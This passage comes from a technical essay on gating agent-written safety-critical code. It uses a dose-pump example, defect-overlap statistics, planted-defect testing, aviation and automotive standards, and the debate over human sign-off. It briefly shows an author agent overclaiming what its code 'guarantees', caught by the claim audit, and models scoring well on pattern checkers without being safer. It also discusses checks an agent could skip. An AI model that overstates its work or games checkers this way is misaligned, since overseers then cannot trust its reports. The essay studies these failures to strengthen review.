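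4. A prover checks the most important rules, where a proof is worth the cost. It usually is for a small, stable piece of code with a precise rule and a severe failure, such as the dose limiter. It probably isn't for the pump's display menus.
5. An AI reviewer examines what remains. It receives the specification, the earlier results and a list of everything the prover assumed.
6. An auditor compares each claim in the description with the evidence.
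7. A named person decides whether to accept the change.

The specification comes first because every later layer checks something against it. Layers 2 to 4 come before the AI review because their results are easier to reproduce and the reviewer can then concentrate on the questions they leave open. The person comes last and sees the least material. Developers can still ask for an AI review earlier, as informal feedback.

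No layer can overrule another, so a favorable AI review can't cancel a failing test. A check that crashes or never runs counts as a failure. When the agent fixes something, the new version goes back to layer 2, because evidence about the old version may no longer apply.

| Layer | Safety code that isn't connected | Broken rule | Overclaim | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved specification | States where the guard must apply | States the rule | Gives the claim a standard | A wrong or missing requirement |
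| Connection and static checks | Catch most bypasses | Catch simple patterns | Can contradict "connected" | Links made at run time; faulty logic |
| Independent tests | Catch it if they use the real entry points | Catch it in the sequences they try | Can contradict "works" | Sequences nobody tried |
| Proof | Catches it if the proof covers every caller | Catches it for every input, if someone wrote the rule down | Establishes exactly what holds | Unproved code, wrong contracts, hardware |
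| AI review | Sometimes catches it | Often catches familiar errors, rarely a private rule | Sometimes catches it | Blind spots it shares with the author |
| Claim audit | Catches it if the agent claimed a connection | Catches it if the agent claimed the rule holds | Catches most | Anything the agent didn't claim |
| Human sign-off | Rarely catches it by reading | Can catch a rule that is wrong for the patient | Decides whether the evidence is enough | Whatever the evidence leaves out |

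### The pump change in the gate

Suppose a clinician has approved the 60-minute rule and the example with doses at 10:59 and 11:01. The agent then needs four versions to reach the last layer:

| Version | Stopped by | Finding | What the agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connection checks | A path from the button to the motor avoids the limiter | Sends the button's requests through the limiter |
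| 2 | Independent tests | Doses of 10 mg at 10:59 and 11:01 deliver 20 mg | Replaces the hourly total with a saved record of each delivery |
| 3 | AI review | Simultaneous requests can deliver 16 mg in an hour | Locks the record from the moment a mode reads it until it has written to it |
| 4 | Claim audit | "Guarantees" covers the motor, which nobody has measured | Limits the claim to the software |

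Version 3 passes its tests and its proof, but the proof assumes that each call to the limiter finishes before the next begins. The AI reviewer sees that assumption on its list, looks for code that could violate it, and finds that both modes can run at the same time. The reviewer writes a test that forces this overlap, and the test fails.

After the claim audit, the safety engineer knows what the team has established about the software and that measurements of the motor are missing. The engineer could accept the code but hold back the pump until someone takes those measurements.

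This constructed example shows the process going well. A real AI reviewer might not have followed up the assumption, and the engineer would have received results showing no problems with a dangerous pump. If the clinician had approved 10 mg when the hospital's protocol allows only 8 mg, the later layers could all have worked correctly and still passed the wrong limit.

Aviation has the same weakness. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and finds that it relies on a separate safety process to supply good requirements. If the requirements are bad, following the standard may produce software that correctly implements them.

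### How many defects two checks miss together

Suppose one check misses 45% of defects, as Opus did at high effort with the Django patches, and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5%.

Without independence, the two rates set only these limits:

max(0, 0.45 + 0.30 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(0.45, 0.30).

The joint miss rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 30%. For 100 defects, the possibilities include:

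| Overlap between the misses | Only the first check misses | Only the second check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| What independence predicts | 31.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| As much as possible | 15 | 0 | 30 |

In the last row, the first check catches nothing the second misses, so removing it would let no more defects through. Zietsman argues that two correlated reviewers move toward this case, where the pair misses about as much as one alone. Defects that are hard for both checks push the miss rate above 13.5%. Checks that work in very different ways, such as a path trace and a test with random doses, are more likely to stay below it.

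Adding more layers doesn't remove the uncertainty. With a third check that misses 20% of defects, the joint miss rate would be 2.7% if the misses were independent, but it could still be as high as 20% if they aren't. A safety case that multiplies the three miss rates needs evidence that the misses are independent.

False alarms also accumulate across layers. If five checks each reject 5% of correct changes, together they reject between 5% and 25% of them, or about 23% if the false alarms are independent. A team can handle this more easily if most rejections come with a failing test or a traced path, which an engineer can quickly confirm or dismiss.

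### Measuring the gate with planted defects

To narrow the range from 0 to 30%, a team has to count the defects that both checks miss. Its ordinary records can't supply this number, because nobody sees those defects until they cause trouble. Planting defects makes them countable:

1. Copy a set of changes that the team has good reason to think are correct, and keep the copies away from any code that could ship.
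2. Put one defect in each of some copies, for example by removing a call to a guard, weakening a condition or strengthening a claim in the description. Leave the other copies alone, to measure false alarms.
3. Run every check on every copy. A working gate stops at the first failure, which would hide how much the checks overlap.
4. For each planted defect, record which checks identified it. A rejection for an unrelated reason doesn't count.

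Suppose a team plants 300 defects. The first check misses 135 (45%), the second misses 90 (30%), and both miss 60 (20%). If the misses were independent, both checks would be expected to miss only 13.5% of the defects (45% × 30%). That estimate is too low, since the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is roughly 16% to 25%. The second check misses 44% of the defects that the first misses, compared with 30% of all the planted defects.

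The team can test the whole gate the same way it tests a single reviewer. If the gate catches all 300 defects in a test, the team can say with 95% confidence that the gate's miss rate is below about 1%. If the gate misses one, that limit rises to about 1.6%. If the team plans a test that allows one miss, it needs 473 defects to support the 1% limit. If it changes the gate in response to the results, it needs new defects for the next test, because a gate adjusted to catch one set will look better on that set than it is.

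This calculation applies only if the planted defects are independent and resemble the real ones. Three hundred variations on 20 mistakes provide much less information than 300 separate mistakes. Planted defects can also be easier to find than real ones, as Mahmud saw in hardware code.

Missing integrations are particularly hard to plant realistically. If a team removes the limiter's call from the button's function, it may leave behind an unused import or a comment that mentions the limit, which a reviewer can notice. An author agent that overlooks the button leaves no such traces, so the team would need to remove them too.

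The largest risk is a kind of defect that nobody thought to plant. If 20% of real defects are of such a kind and the gate misses all of them, its overall miss rate is at least 20%, even if it catches every other defect. Past incidents can reveal some of the missing kinds. The team can also give the author agent many tasks, check its work with unusually thorough tests, and save the defects it makes naturally. This takes more work than planting a defect by altering a line of code, but the saved defects are closer to those the gate will face.

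### When a checker rewards the wrong code

A gate can also fail because code passes a check without becoming safer. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, found an example at AUMOVIO, which makes automotive software. They compared human-written production code from before the company introduced its AI assistant with code that language models generated for the same 822 functions.

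The researchers counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and AUTOSAR, two sets of standards for automotive software. The rules included checking a pointer before using it and keeping the software's layers separate. The researchers detected violations with regular expressions, which look for patterns in the text of the code.

| Average violations per function | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
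|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned on selected company code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

Every model's C code outscored the engineers' code, which was already running in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded from the code that the checkers were rewarding repetition. The models tended to check every pointer and boundary inside each function, while the engineers often left out a check because the calling code already guarantees the condition. A pattern checker can't detect that guarantee, so it reports a violation.

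The extra checks take up memory on a small controller and make it harder to determine how long the code takes to run, which matters if a brake has to respond in time.

The models had another advantage because their prompts included the rules the researchers used for scoring. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. The researchers did not compile the generated functions, test them or check that they met their requirements, so the study can't establish which code was better.

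The pump agent could improve its score on a pattern checker by adding pointer checks throughout the limiter, but the button would still bypass the limiter. A team can use pattern checkers as a quick filter, as the researchers recommend, but it shouldn't treat a low violation count as evidence of safety. It should be especially careful about training or prompting the author agent to reduce that count.

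The study also included a two-week pilot with nine of AUMOVIO's developers. Their assistant had separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, and developers could start the verification tool themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." Developers named verification as their most-used tool slightly more often than the other two, and some ran it on code they had written themselves. One developer said the generated code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. All of these answers are self-reported, and nine developers are too few to support firm conclusions.

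### Independence and tools in safety standards

Safety standards address who has to check the work at the gate and when a project can rely on a tool to do it.

DO-178C assigns aircraft software to levels according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives. According to Holloway and Graydon, Level B requires independent verification of ten objectives about requirements, code and data, and of some further objectives about test coverage. One of the ten is that the source code complies with its detailed requirements, which is much of what a code reviewer checks.

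The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to meet its rules on airborne software. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the qualification of tools, meaning the work of showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains that a project must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the tool's output. The required tool qualification level (TQL) runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives levels that correspond to these uses:

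| How the project uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| The tool could miss an error, and its result justifies reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| The tool could miss an error, but other checks stay in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

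IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, also requires the assessor to be more independent as the possible harm grows. The assessor may have to be a different person, or come from a different department or organization. The standard puts a tool that can miss an error but can't introduce one in class T2, and a tool whose output can end up in the running program in class T3. An AI reviewer that only comments would fit T2, while an author agent would fit T3.

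ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has a similar scale of independence for its main safety reviews. Its requirements for tools depend on whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and on how likely the rest of the process is to catch the malfunction. A tool needs no qualification if the project can be highly confident of catching a malfunction; otherwise, the project needs more evidence about the tool.

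All three standards therefore make the required evidence depend on how the project uses the tool. An engineer can check an AI reviewer's finding by running a test or following a path through the code, but it is much harder to check that the reviewer was right to find nothing. A project can use an AI reviewer as an extra source of findings without proving much about it. But if the project drops another check because the reviewer found nothing, it is relying on the reviewer's recall.

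### Whether a second model is independent

DO-178C says that verification is independent when someone other than the developer performs it, and that a tool may do the equivalent of the human's work. That wording leaves room for software, but it predates language models that can write or review a whole program.

A second model could fail to be independent in two ways. One person controls both the author and the reviewer if the engineer responsible for the author agent also chooses the reviewer's instructions and decides which findings to dismiss. The two models may also miss the same defects. Using another company's model could help with the shared misses, but it doesn't change who controls the review. Zietsman adds that without a written specification, even two very different models have no independent standard to check against.

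On the most defensible reading, an independent engineer can use a second model as a tool, but the model can't replace the engineer. The engineer should control the model's instructions and version, and decide which findings to dismiss. Zinovyeva and colleagues likewise keep their checker separate from the code generator, because models from the same family can both miss the same defect.

In principle, a project could qualify an AI reviewer and then rely on it when it finds nothing, but this would be difficult. To qualify a conventional tool, engineers can list the errors it must detect and test each one. "Finds serious defects" is too vague a requirement to test this way. The FAA also expects developers to analyze the effect of any change to a qualified tool or its environment, so a model that its supplier updates without notice would be a poor candidate. A narrower tool, such as one that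 reports every path to the motor that avoids the limiter, would be easier to qualify, but a conventional program can do most of that job.

### What regulators have published recently

Recent guidance mostly deals with other uses of AI. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to November 10, 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

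SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies, were preparing guidelines for aircraft systems that use machine learning and planned to publish them in June 2026. A model that helps engineers review conventional flight software on the ground is a different case because it never becomes part of the aircraft.

The closest medical guidance is the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*. The agency issued the current version on February 3, 2026, according to NSF's *FDA Final Guidance Computer Software Assurance (CSA)* (2026). The guidance covers software that manufacturers use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, and recommends more rigorous checks where the risk is greater. A pump maker's AI reviewer could plausibly fall under it if the reviewer is part of the quality system. The guidance is not binding. Because it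 concerns the manufacturer's tools, following it wouldn't establish that the pump's own software is safe.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on the safety of AI inside cars. A car maker that wants to rely on an AI reviewer would still have to justify it under ISO 26262's general rules for tools.

### The dispute over human sign-off

Some researchers doubt that human review is worth keeping for most software. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now serve all its purposes, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team, and can do so faster and at lower cost.

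Monperrus' best argument is that human review now delays agent-written code while giving little protection. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle mistake. The reviewer sees that the code looks right and the tests pass, and approves it because a real investigation would take too long. Monperrus cites earlier research at Microsoft, which found that even reviews of human-written code rarely caught deep errors in logic, and research at Google, which found that developers spent 10–15% of their working hours on review.

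The paper presents no new data, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents write code. To address missed defects, it proposes running several independent agents and requiring all of them to agree before approval. Yet when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested programs by different coding agents, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Agents may behave differently when reviewing code than when writing it, but a team would have to measure this difference before relying on it.

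Monperrus is less radical about safety-critical code than the paper's title suggests. The paper reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, and the pump's code would qualify.

Kamalı and colleagues argue that people should keep control of the gates for all code, because someone has to exercise judgment, answer for the result and understand the system well enough to maintain it. They cite a study in which people who reviewed code with AI help found more minor issues but no additional serious defects. That result is a reason not to use AI comments to guide human attention, but also a reason to doubt that people with AI help will catch what the AI missed.

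In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what made agents' changes across several files hard to review. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". A reviewer can't reliably ask an agent why it made a choice, and the agent presents risky and routine lines with the same confidence. The researchers designed a tool that marks the risk of each file and line, so that people can spend their time on the riskiest code. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. The respondents had watched an animation of the tool but had not used it, so whether it helps them find defects is still unknown.

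Zietsman would change the order of the work. Without a specification, an AI reviewer can compare the code only with itself, so people should write executable specifications first and let conventional software enforce them. Zietsman sorts the remaining defects by whether a specification could catch them:

| Kind of defect | Zietsman's remedy |
|---|---|
| Someone could have specified the behavior but didn't | Write the missing scenario |
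| Too many combinations to specify one by one | Generate tests from general properties; use AI reviewers only if they are genuinely different from the author |
| The failure depends on conditions in the running system | Monitor the system in operation |
| The code works but violates the intended design | Enforce the written design rules, then use AI review for the unwritten ones |
| The specification itself is wrong | Learn from users and domain experts |

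This classification leaves AI review mainly with the fourth kind of defect, such as a half-finished move to a new design. Zietsman acknowledges that nobody has tested the classification on real defects. Its limits on AI review are also hard to reconcile with Zietsman's first experiment, in which Claude found all five textbook bugs without a specification. Missing a scenario is an ordinary human mistake, and an AI reviewer that sometimes notices one is worth running even if nobody should depend on it. The seven-layer gate therefore puts specifications first, as Zietsman recommends, but also uses the AI reviewer to look for other kinds of defects.

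The three positions depend partly on values, such as whether someone must be answerable for a death. They also depend on facts that researchers could measure:

| Disputed fact | Why it matters | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How many serious defects people find after AI review | If they find almost none, Monperrus' case is much stronger | Give people changes that AI reviewers approved, some with known defects |
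| How much the misses of author agents and AI reviewers overlap | If they overlap heavily, adding more AI reviewers won't replace other checks | Test reviewers on defects that the author agents made naturally |
| How much of the required behavior people can specify in advance, and at what cost | If they can specify most of it, Zietsman's order leaves little for reviewers to find | Trace past incidents to rules that were present, missing or wrong |
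| Whether people examine the evidence before they sign | If they don't, sign-off provides accountability but little protection | Plant faults in the evidence and count how many people notice |

A pump maker could run the last of these tests with its own staff. It might send a safety engineer the results for version 4, but with the restart test result taken from version 2. If the engineer signs anyway, the company should use software to check the version numbers and give the engineer less to read.
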